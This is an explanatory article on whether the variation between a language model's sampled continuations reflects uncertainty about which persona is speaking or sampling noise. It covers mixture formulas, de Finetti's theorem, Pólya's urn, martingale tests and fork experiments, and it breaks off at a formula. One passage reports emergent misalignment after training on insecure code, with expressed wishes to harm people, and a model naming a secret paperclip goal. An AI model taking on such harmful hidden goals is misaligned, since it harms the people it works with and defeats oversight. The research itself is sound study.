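# Why sampled continuations differ: uncertainty about which persona is speaking, or sampling noise

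## Why a language model gives different answers to the same prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A simpler program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network to get the next token. Because each draw is random, the same prompt usually leads to different texts on different runs, which is why pressing "regenerate" in a chatbot usually gives a different answer. A continuation is the text a model produces after a prompt, and a sample is one continuation.

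Researchers explain the differences between continuations in more than one way. One possibility is that the network has learned to imitate many writers, the prompt leaves open which of them is speaking, and each sample shows a different character. Another is that the same character speaks every time, and its words vary from run to run as any person's would. Some of the variation may also come from the program that draws the tokens, and from its settings.

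A language model might continue the prompt "Are bugs real?" with "Yes. Insects are animals with six legs and a hard outer skeleton," "Real enough to eat my whole weekend. Check your loop index," or "Is anything?" These could be the voices of a biology teacher, a programmer and a bored teenager, but a single joker on a web forum could also have written all three on different days. The program that draws each word could also be responsible, at least for "Is anything?" If the network gave "Is" one chance in two hundred as the opening word, the program could still have drawn it, and the rest of the continuation would then have had to fit. A setting that discards improbable words would have ruled that continuation out. The three texts alone are compatible with all of these explanations.

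### How a continuation comes about

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. Autoregressive sampling means drawing a token from this distribution, appending it and repeating. The paper describes the possible continuations as a tree that branches at every token, and each run follows one path through it. The probability of a path is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an unlikely early token makes the whole path rare. It also changes the probability of every later token.

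Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. Given the start of a forum thread, a base model writes more of the thread. Companies then usually train the network further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, rewarding replies that people judge helpful or accurate. The resulting post-trained model still works by continuing text. The software lays the conversation out as a script, and the network continues the assistant's part.

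A persona is a speaker with fairly stable traits whose words the model predicts. It may be a real author, a character in a novel or the helpful assistant in a commercial chatbot.

### The mixture formula

If the speaker is uncertain, the probability of a continuation is an average over the possible speakers:

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

Here u is the continuation, c is the context (the prompt and any earlier conversation) and z is the speaker. The term p(z | c) is the probability of that speaker given the context, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that this speaker would then produce u. The sum runs over all speakers. This distribution is a mixture, meaning that one can sample from it by picking a component (here, a speaker) with some probability and then drawing from that component. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write the mixture with an integral instead of a sum in *Pretrained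 Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. They apply it to base models and run experiments comparing base and post-trained models as simulators of human users.

In an invented example, the speaker who answers "Are bugs real?" is the teacher with probability 0.6, the programmer with probability 0.3 and the teenager with probability 0.1. They open with "Yes" 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively. The probability that a continuation opens with "Yes" is therefore 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02, or 71 per cent. A single speaker who opens with "Yes" 71 per cent of the time would give the same figure.

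There is an apparent difficulty, which is that autoregressive sampling contains no step where anything picks a speaker. It doesn't need one. Once "Yes" is on the page, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities for the speakers: each one's share of the 71 per cent. The teacher rises to 76 per cent, the programmer falls to 21 and the teenager to 3. These updated probabilities are the posterior over personas, and the next token comes from a mixture with the new weights. For two tokens x₁ and x₂ the calculation is

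p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) = p(x₁ | c) · Σ_z [p(z | c) · p(x₁ | c, z) / p(x₁ | c)] · p(x₂ | c, x₁, z)

The factor p(x₁ | c) cancels, which leaves Σ_z p(z | c) · p(x₁ | c, z) · p(x₂ | c, x₁, z). This is the probability of the two tokens if one speaker is chosen at the start and writes both. The same cancellation works for a text of any length, so a perfect token-by-token predictor produces the same distribution of text as a procedure that picks a speaker in advance.

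Between-persona variation comes from the first term in the formula, and it arises because different speakers produced the continuations. Within-persona variation comes from the second term and would remain even if the speaker were fixed. Decoding, the procedure that turns token probabilities into text, is not part of the formula but can increase or reduce the variation. Greedy decoding, for example, always takes the most probable token, so it yields one continuation per prompt, however many speakers the prompt allows. Temperature and truncation settings change the token probabilities less drastically. Plain sampling draws from the network's unaltered probabilities, so it adds no distortion.

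Both readings involve a random draw, so "it's just random sampling" is a weaker objection to the persona reading than it sounds. The readings differ on whether the draw determines which persona is speaking or only what a single persona writes.

The answer also depends on how finely one divides z. Kang and colleagues include emotions, beliefs and goals in it, so a cheerful teacher and a tired teacher would be two values of z. Someone who counts them as one person in two moods would attribute the same difference to variation within a persona.

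### Models of many authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network (an LSTM, an older design than the transformers behind current models) to predict them, without labelling the authors.

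Of the articles sampled from the trained network, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and the remaining 36 per cent only with an O-type author. Different samples could directly contradict each other, but most were internally coherent, as if a single author had written each one. Articles from the same persona also varied, since two A-type articles need not list the same propositions.

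Andreas also trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token, and it identified the author type of new articles 98 per cent of the time. This is about the highest accuracy possible, assuming that the A and B sets are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick propositions at random. An O-type author then writes five propositions in a row from the same set one time in sixteen, and no reader could tell such an article from an A-type or B-type one. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, even the best possible reader errs on one article in 48, for an accuracy of 98 per cent. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time. So the author variable helped cause this network's output, and wasn't only a convenient way to describe it.

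He claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the context, and that these representations shape the text that follows. No set of beliefs is fixed at the start, and information about the speaker enters gradually as sampling adds tokens. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what the model as a whole believes, because beliefs belong to the individual authors it models.

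The context can shift the odds considerably. Andreas cites experiments with TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20. Neither prompt contained any facts about the test questions. We would expect this result if the prompt changes p(z | c), but the prompt could also change how a single speaker behaves, and a change in average truthfulness doesn't distinguish between the two.

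Shanahan and colleagues take their vocabulary from janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2022 proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator and the characters it generates as simulacra. They focus on base models, and say a dialogue agent (a language model set up to hold a conversation) is more like an improvising performer than an actor who has studied a part. In their account, the agent maintains a "superposition of simulacra" consistent with the conversation so far. "Superposition" comes from quantum physics, but they define it as a distribution over all possible simulacra, which is close to the posterior over personas. Their main example is a game of twenty questions in which the agent never chooses an object beforehand.

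They use superposition as a way of talking about behaviour. They say outright that they don't mean to imply that simulacra are, or could be, explicitly represented inside a dialogue agent, and that they see no need to take a stance on the matter. Andreas makes the bolder claim, the one that experiments on a network's internals can support or refute.

### What post-training leaves open

Most people never use a base model, so it matters whether any uncertainty about the speaker survives post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it does. On their account, pre-training gives the network a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about the character called the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with a wanted reply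 and serves as evidence, giving more weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would reply that way and less to the others.

The outcome is a posterior distribution over Assistant personas, so chance at runtime and the contents of the context can still affect which Assistant appears in a particular conversation. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character across contexts, that the model always stays in character, that it simulates the character well, or that the Assistant's traits account for everything the system does.

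One of their cases concerns models that, after being trained to write insecure code, express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code might be malicious, a saboteur, or sarcastic, and training on such code makes the model give more weight to all of these hypotheses. If several keep substantial weight, repeated samples from one prompt should differ in character as well as in wording. In another case, they began Claude Opus 4's reply with a line about not revealing a secret goal, and the model went on to name paperclips, the stock goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. They think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the network drew on AI characters from its earlier training. They print only one continuation, so the case shows that context can bring out an odd persona but doesn't show how often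 chance would produce a different one.

Kang and colleagues expect much less variety. They hold that developers design post-training to give the model a single consistent voice, and that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context. A personality that doesn't depend on the context could still vary from sample to sample, but if the model has the single voice they describe, it would vary little. They disagree with Marks and colleagues about how wide the posterior remains, and a particular model could fall anywhere between the two positions.

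*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a post-trained model, gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", to the effect that there is no definitive answer. The temperature was 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unaltered, and the model often put more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single token. The base model davinci gave much more varied replies. Decoding can't explain the difference, because the token probabilities were already narrower before sampling.

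It is less clear how far this generalises. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples and did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings as a reward signal. It also identifies RLHF models whose outputs were more varied than those of base models.

Samples can also agree when the facts are quite uncertain. If a claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, a well-behaved assistant should answer "probably" in every sample. If the samples came instead from a mixture of confident authors, four fifths of whom believe the claim, four out of five would be "yes".

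### The sceptic's case

A user sees only the text, and different answers don't necessarily come from different speakers. The mixture formula can't show whether they do, because any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture of speakers. The formula holds whether each possible continuation has its own "speaker" or a single speaker accounts for all of them.

Real people wrote most of the training text, so the mixture does describe where the data came from. Kang and colleagues add that training pushes the model's distribution towards that of the corpus, and that the two match in an idealised limit. But a network could match that distribution without computing anything that corresponds to a speaker. This defence of the mixture concerns only outputs, so it takes the question of what the network computes internally no further than Shanahan and colleagues did.

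Samples that fall into distinct groups may be divided by something other than persona. If a prompt asks about "bugs", the same writer might take the word to mean insects or software faults. Samples could also divide by genre, or because the network repeats itself. For example, if the prompt asks for a long run of coin flips and the network tends to continue any streak it has begun, some samples will fill up with heads and others with tails, though no persona is involved.

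Besides the toy encyclopedia, Andreas describes work by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and forcing it to an extreme value changed the sentiment of the network's output. So a network trained on real text can represent something about its author and use it when generating text. A reviewer's attitude to a product is much less than a persona, though, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the ordinary variation between samples depends on that neuron.

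Andreas acknowledges that real models infer their authors less cleanly than the toy network did. He opens his paper with a continuation in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but had also eaten it throughout childhood because she always made it. He generated it with greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain the contradiction. The text has no coherent author, so anyone sorting samples by speaker would have trouble classifying it.

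## How a mixture of speakers differs statistically from one noisy speaker

The mixture formula can fit any set of continuations until we specify how many speakers there are and how each one behaves, which gives it testable predictions. Suppose a prompt leaves two personas equally likely. Persona A says yes to any question with probability 0.9, and persona B does so with probability 0.1. Whichever persona is speaking gives each answer independently of its other answers. A rival model has one speaker who says yes to any question with probability 0.5.

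### One answer per sample

A user asks one question and regenerates the answer a thousand times. Under the two-persona model, the chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as under the single-speaker model. Each run starts afresh from the same prompt, so the answers are independent under both models, and any particular list of a thousand answers is equally probable under both. Even a million answers wouldn't distinguish the models, and neither would reading the network's token probabilities directly, since the probability of yes is 0.5 under both.

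Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make the same point in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* about any yes-or-no variable with a hidden yes-rate. Runs of several answers identify how the hidden rate is distributed, but draws of the next answer alone do not.

Pollsters have a version of this problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that neither toplines (the overall percentages for each survey question) nor crosstabs (those percentages broken down by group) show how one person's answers are related. In that study, language models played survey respondents. With a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, respondents defined by their demographics reproduced the correlations between answers with an error of 2.51. Giving respondents lasting predispositions cut the error to 1.65, while giving them hobbies and daily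 routines cut it only to 2.10.

A thousand one-word answers can't show whether they came from a mixture of speakers or one noisy speaker, because each answer gives only one observation of its speaker. Most continuations are longer, and a paragraph contains many choices, so one sample can give several observations of the same speaker. The evidence is in how the choices within each text go together, which the spread across texts doesn't show.

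### Several answers in one continuation

The user now asks two different questions in the same conversation. If A is speaking, both answers are yes with probability 0.81 and both are no with probability 0.01, so they agree 82 per cent of the time. B's answers agree equally often, though usually on no. The single speaker's answers agree half of the time. In a hundred such conversations, we would expect 82 agreements from the mixture and 50, give or take about 5, from the single speaker, so a hundred conversations are plenty to tell the two apart.

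If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, each answer has a variance of 0.25 under either model. In the mixture, 0.16 of this comes from the difference between the personas, since A and B are each 0.4 away from the average, and the remaining 0.09 comes from randomness in each persona's answers. The correlation between two answers, called the intraclass correlation, is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64, for the mixture and zero for the single speaker.

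After a yes, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next answer is yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a no, the probability of a yes is 0.18. Someone who can see the token probabilities could compare these two numbers without sampling.

The gap between the models widens as the conversation gets longer. Over ten questions, A averages nine yeses and B averages one, while the overall average is five. Each persona is four away from that average, which contributes a variance of 16. Each persona's own unpredictability adds 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, for a total of 16.9, compared with 2.5 for the single speaker. The single speaker's most common result is five yeses and five noes, which occurs in 25 per cent of its conversations but only about one in 670 of the mixture's.

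A first answer from one conversation and a second answer from another agree half of the time under both models. Any agreement above this baseline within a single conversation must come from something the two answers share.

A real persona that says yes to "Is tea better than coffee?" should say no to "Is coffee better than tea?", rather than lean towards yes on both. Stable personas therefore produce a negative correlation between the two answers. A researcher needs to know which answers go together for a given persona, and can't just count agreements.

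### What else could correlate the answers

An infinite sequence of answers is exchangeable if the probability of any finite stretch depends only on how many yeses it contains and not on their order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every such sequence is a mixture of coins. That is, there is a distribution μ over yes-rates θ such that a particular run of n answers with k yeses has probability

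P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

In the two-persona model, μ puts half its weight on 0.9 and half on 0.1, while in the single-speaker model it puts all its weight on 0.5.

The theorem provides only a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with no interpretation of those numbers, so it doesn't prove that answers are correlated because of who is speaking. In a story about a picnic, for example, the answers to "Did they eat outside?" and "Did the children swim?" will mostly be yes if the day was sunny and mostly no if it rained, whoever the narrator is.

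The theorem also requires the sequence to be infinite or the start of an infinite one. For example, two answers that always disagree, with either order equally likely, form an exchangeable pair. No mixture of coins can produce this pair, because differences between coins can only make answers agree more often than chance.

Even when answers come from a mixture of personas, a short conversation doesn't determine which mixture produced them. Consider a mixture of three personas: one always says yes (probability 0.32), one always says no (0.32), and one says yes half of the time (0.36). Two answers from this mixture agree with probability 0.82, the same as for the mixture of A and B. Three answers don't distinguish the two mixtures either. With four answers the probabilities differ slightly, since all four are yes 34.3 per cent of the time with three personas and 32.8 per cent with two.

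The components can also be fixed lists of answers instead of coins. Ten answers from the single noisy speaker have the same distribution as a mixture of 1,024 equally likely speakers, each reading out a different fixed list. In that description, all of the variation is between personas. An infinite exchangeable sequence has only one decomposition into coins, but a researcher needs something besides the answers to justify calling the components people.

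The most serious problem comes from an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. The urn starts with nine balls marked yes and nine marked no. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with 32 more of the same kind. After one yes, 41 of the 50 balls are marked yes, so the second draw agrees with the first 82 per cent of the time. The urn contains no persona, and the draws tend to agree only because each one changes the mix of balls for the next.

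The order of the draws does not affect their probability. The probability of yes, yes, no is 9/18 × 41/50 × 9/82, and the probability of yes, no, yes is 9/18 × 9/50 × 41/82. The numerators are the same three numbers in a different order, so both products are 0.045. The draws are therefore exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem they have exactly the distribution of some mixture of coins. Here the coins' yes-rates follow a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 9/32, which is U-shaped, so most of the coins land on yes nearly always or almost never.

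| | One speaker | A and B | Three personas | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer is yes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers agree | 50% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Variance of the yes-count over ten answers | 2.5 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| All ten answers are the same | 0.2% | 34.9% | 64.1% | 51.8% |
| Five yeses and five noes | 24.6% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

With enough ten-answer conversations, a researcher could distinguish this urn from A and B, but no amount of data would let them distinguish it from its matching mixture of coins. As draws accumulate, the urn's share of yes-balls settles at a level that differs from run to run. Someone who sees only the draws can't know whether a run had its level from the start or reached it because earlier draws influenced later ones.

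Language models tend to continue a streak once it has begun. A model that outputs yes ten times in a row may have settled on persona A, or it may have had no particular persona and continued the streak.

### Interventions that could separate inference from copying

With a human speaker and a real urn, a simple intervention would tell the two apart. If A or B is filling in a questionnaire and someone else ticks "yes" on the first line while they look away, this doesn't change who is answering, so the next answer is still yes with probability 0.5. But adding 32 yes-balls to the urn raises the probability of yes to 0.82.

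The same method is harder to use on a language model. The network computes its next probabilities from the text alone, so an inserted "yes" has the same effect as a sampled one. The probability rises to 0.82 whether the network infers the speaker, with the inserted "yes" as evidence for A, or copies its past answers. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to insert text for which they predict different results.

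Opposed questions are one way to distinguish a network that repeats words from one that has inferred who is speaking. After an inserted yes to "Is tea better than coffee?", a network that repeats words should become more likely to answer yes to "Is coffee better than tea?", while one that has inferred that the speaker prefers tea should become less likely to. But any model that keeps its statements consistent will pass this test, even if it was never uncertain about the speaker. A more informative test would be to insert a remark that fits A's character but doesn't answer a question, such as a mention of A's job. If yes answers then become more common, the network can't simply be copying an earlier yes.

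The experimenter could also attribute the inserted answer to a third person in the conversation. If that person says yes, it is little evidence about whether the model's own character is A or B, so speaker inference predicts a small change, while copying from anywhere in the context predicts a large one. A large change is easier to interpret, because a small one would also fit a network that copies only its own turns. The third person should not be the user, because post-trained models have a known tendency to agree with their users.

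Before the first sampled token, the network's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, can't show whether a run will turn out to be A or B. Every run of the same prompt begins with the same text, so the activations at that point are the same apart from rounding, and there is no separate place where a choice of speaker is stored. A researcher can still check whether the network already represents A and B as alternatives, and whether pushing this representation towards A changes all of the later answers in A's direction. A network that only copies its earlier output has nothing to copy at that point. In a similar test, Andreas started his toy network from the average state for A-type articles and got mostly A-type text.

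Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested the effect of inserted answers on 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to about 73 billion parameters. The main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, which invites uncertainty about who is speaking. Armstrong then asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is chess a sport?", wrote Yes or No as the model's own reply, and asked a different question about the same thing. The experiment used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The Yes and No versions of each conversation differed by one token.

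Changing the inserted answer from No to Yes moved the probability of a yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. In the two-persona example, the change would be 64 points. The comparison is rough, because in about two thirds of the test pairs the post-trained models already assigned at least 99 per cent probability to one answer to the second question. Nearly every persona the model might adopt would have to give the same answer to those questions.

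If the models had only been repeating a word, an inserted Yes would always have made the next Yes more likely. It did so for every pair in the smallest Qwen3 model, but for only 12 per cent of pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The share was 63 to 93 per cent in three base models and 44 to 52 per cent in their post-trained versions. So word repetition could explain much of the base models' behaviour, but it can't explain that of the post-trained models.

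Speaker inference doesn't obviously explain them either. When Armstrong gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a helpful-assistant prompt instead of the survey prompt, the share of pairs with a positive effect rose from 12 to 81 per cent. Different kinds of people may combine their opinions differently, but it's hard to think of a population in which almost none of the opinions that go together for survey respondents go together for assistants.

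Armstrong also compared the activations at the inserted answer and found that the difference between Yes and No lay mostly along one direction shared across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model. A habitual yes-sayer like A would need only one dimension, while a person with separate views on chess, food and politicians would seem to need more. Removing the direction also changed how some models answered questions on their own, so it carries part of the model's general disposition to say yes or no. These measurements were taken after an answer had appeared, always in the model's own turn, so they don't show whether the network represented several possible speakers beforehand.

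### Training a model on pairs of answers

Copying would be easier to rule out if the second answer came from someone who had never seen the first. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method around this idea. One of its examples, similar to the one used here, is a model that predicts heads with probability 0.5. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to determine which of two oppositely biased coins it has.

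"Experts Don't Cheat" proposes collecting two independent answers, y₁ and y₂, to each input x and training a model to predict both, letting it see y₁ before it predicts y₂. It compares this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answers, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. Similarly, the first toss of a coin known to be fair contains no information about the second, but if the coin is one of two differently biased coins, the first toss helps to identify which one it is.

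The amount of "cheating" gives a measure of what the model doesn't know:

V(y | x) = p(y | x) · [p(y₂ = y | y₁ = y, x) − p(y | x)]

For personas A and B, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the same as the between-persona variance calculated earlier. For the single speaker, V is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove the general result: if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared distance between its predicted probability and the true one, across the inputs it can't tell apart. Calibrated means, for example, that events the model gives a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time.

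The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the true distribution, but it needs real pairs of answers to the same input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the method to predictions of continuous quantities, states that a model trained on only one answer per input can estimate the total uncertainty but can't divide it into its components. So putting an ordinary chatbot's answer back into the prompt and measuring how much the next answer changes isn't enough. Ordinary text contains many pairs of statements by the same author, but the author remembered the first while writing the second, so a network trained on such text also learns the author's habits of repetition.

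To measure uncertainty about the speaker, both answers in a pair would have to come from the same speaker, who couldn't remember the first answer when giving the second. If two randomly chosen people answered instead, the model would learn no correlation between their answers, however much people differed.

This happens in one of Johnson and colleagues' experiments. They trained a network to predict the labels that two random people gave the same small photograph, using photographs that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. Disagreement between people therefore counted as noise, and they wanted to estimate how far the network's prediction was from the true spread of human labels. Their best model predicted an average squared error of 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble, which estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between eight separately trained networks, predicted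 0.014 when its actual error was 0.053.

The second experiment used a small transformer trained from scratch to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number." Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned them better. It never learned digit 2,506, and when it made a random claim about that digit, its second claim usually fitted the first. After "Sure, that's six" appeared once, the model was about four times as likely to produce it again. The model had learned that digit 236 is eight. In one high-temperature sample, its first statement about that digit was wrong, and its second statement contradicted the mistake.

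The π model shows how inference differs from imitation. An urn would have repeated the mistake, but the π model used the earlier answer only when it lacked the information, because it had trained on pairs for which this was the right policy. Its calibration was imperfect. The ratio of the probability before cheating to the probability after it should never exceed 1, but it sometimes did, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly after a garbled first statement.

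Their third test used a grid with a frozen lake that had an unsafe patch. The expert demonstrators could always see the patch, but the model could see it only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair shared the same patch, so the first route gave some information about where it was. When the patch was hidden, filtering out the routes on which the model cheated left only those that went around the lake. The hidden patch corresponds to the unknown speaker, since it stayed the same for both routes and the model couldn't see it.

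All of these models had trained on pairs. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired data to fine-tune large models, but their results don't measure how uncertain an existing chatbot is about its persona.

### The martingale test

Falck and colleagues developed a test that works on existing models. They wanted to know whether in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, follows the rules of Bayesian inference. If it does, and the order of the examples is irrelevant, the model's predictions should have the martingale property:

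p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁ … zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁ … zₙ)

Here z₁ to zₙ are the answers so far, and k is any number of steps ahead. The model's prediction for the next answer has to match its prediction for the answer k steps ahead, averaged over the answers it might generate in between. A model's own random draws give it no new information, so its predictions shouldn't shift in a foreseeable direction as it generates answers.

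In the two-persona model, after one yes, the chance that the second answer is yes is 0.82. If the second answer is yes, the chance that the third is yes rises to 0.89. If the second is no, that chance falls back to 0.5. The expected chance of a yes on the third answer is therefore 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.82, the same as for the second.

The single noisy speaker also passes the martingale test, because the probability stays at 0.5 throughout. Pólya's urn passes too. The test therefore can't distinguish between one speaker, several speakers and self-imitation like the urn's. It can detect a sequence that isn't equivalent to any mixture of coins.

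Some forms of copying do fail it. Suppose a model looks only at its latest answer and repeats it with probability 0.82. Neighbouring answers have a correlation of 0.64, just as they do with A and B. But the chance that a yes is followed by another yes two answers later is only 0.70, and the correlation between the first and tenth answers is about 0.02. With a fixed persona, that correlation would still be 0.64. In long continuations, researchers can therefore check whether the correlation fades with distance, as it should if the model is imitating recent text, or stays constant, as it should if the speaker is stable.

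Falck and colleagues tested both consequences by checking whether the average answer drifts along a generated run and whether the covariance between two answers depends on how far apart they are. They used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. In the main experiment, they showed each model 50 tosses of a simulated coin, had it generate more, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model.

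Over 25 further tosses, most of the models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, the models deviated more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on a list of invented patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease. The largest GPT-3 did better on coins than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that the later models' instruction tuning may be responsible.

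They concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, even though their test was fairly lenient. They kept the runs short and removed outliers because a small chance of going astray at each step adds up. At 1 per cent per toss, a run of 100 tosses has a 63 per cent chance of going wrong somewhere.

Failing the martingale test does not rule out a mixture of personas, because the mixture formula allows each speaker's answers to depend on order and on what has already been said. A single person may say yes more often towards the end of a conversation, and a mixture of such people fails the test. The failures do count against the narrower claim that these models behave exactly as if they had inferred a coin's fixed bias from the examples and kept tossing that coin.

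Later work has mostly accepted the result and argued about its importance. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) agrees that the failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction in present models. It proposes measuring the shortfall as the number of extra bits the model would need to encode a sequence compared with a Bayesian reference. This number can stay small even when the order of the examples affects the predictions. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a more practical approach, encouraging the model to generate text that doesn't depend on order and filtering out generations that break the Bayesian assumptions.

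*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to a model's reasoning by comparing the probability the model gives a claim before reasoning with the change in that probability afterwards. If the starting value predicts the change, the model isn't only responding to new evidence. A persona that becomes more convinced of whatever it already believed as it reasons would produce this pattern, and so would a network that copies its first sentence.

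Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from coin tosses to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When they first put five independently sampled answers into the prompt, most of the drift disappeared. They also reduced the drift by fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

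They interpret the levelling-off as the model reaching a coherent belief, but say that the mechanism isn't fully clear and that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. Their tentative explanation is a feedback loop in which the model's past answers give it information about how varied its answers are. An urn settles down through a similar loop, so the stability doesn't show that the model started with a fixed belief or a fixed speaker.

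Asking for many answers at once also changed the answers. On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B was 78 per cent accurate when asked once. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long run of repeated answers, without the five sampled answers in the prompt. The instruction to keep answering is part of the context, so it can change the probabilities of the possible speakers, how each one behaves, or both.

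## Experiments that regenerate or fork a conversation

When a model gives many answers in one continuation, each answer can influence the next. Researchers can avoid this by forking the conversation, which means copying it at some point and continuing each copy separately. The copies don't contain each other's answers, so if they agree, it can't be because one answer influenced another. A chatbot's "regenerate" button makes the simplest kind of fork, since it deletes the last reply and draws a new one from the same text.

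### Twenty questions without an object

Shanahan and colleagues use the regenerate button in their twenty-questions example. A user tells a dialogue agent to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. The agent names something that fits all its answers. When the user regenerates that reply, the agent sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. A player who had picked an object at the start would name the same one every time. They present this as an argument and report no counts.

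The argument works because both runs start from the same text and activations. If either had fixed the object, both runs would have named it. Two runs that name the same object would show less, because a model that says "elephant" every time may just have a strong bias towards elephants. Shanahan and colleagues add that an agent could easily overcome the problem by recording an object in a hidden monologue, or in encoded form in the visible dialogue.

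An agent can play twenty questions well without having an object in mind. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the argument into a classroom exercise, compares this to a "surprise version" of the game that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, the players secretly agree not to pick an object, and each may answer as they like as long as some object fits all the answers so far. The guesser can't tell from a single game that no object was picked.

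If the players also give each answer with the right probability, saying yes 30 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of the remaining possibilities call for a yes, their games have exactly the same distribution as games in which someone picks an object at the start. For the same reason, a token-by-token predictor can behave like a mixture of speakers although nothing ever picks one. The mixture reading therefore requires the model's answers to fit a single set of probabilities, but it doesn't require the model to commit to anything, and it predicts that the revealed object will vary when the reveal is regenerated.

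### Yes-probabilities that should sum to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with numbers. They told a model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then wrote the model's reply themselves, always using the same words to claim that it had thought of one. Next they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. They asked each question 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation.

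Their score, the Empirical State Mass (ESM), is the sum of the yes-rates:

ESM(M, X) = Σᵢ P̂(yes | Tᵢ)

M is the model, X is the set of numbers from 1 to n, Tᵢ is the conversation that ends with the question about i, and P̂ is the fraction of runs in which the model said yes.

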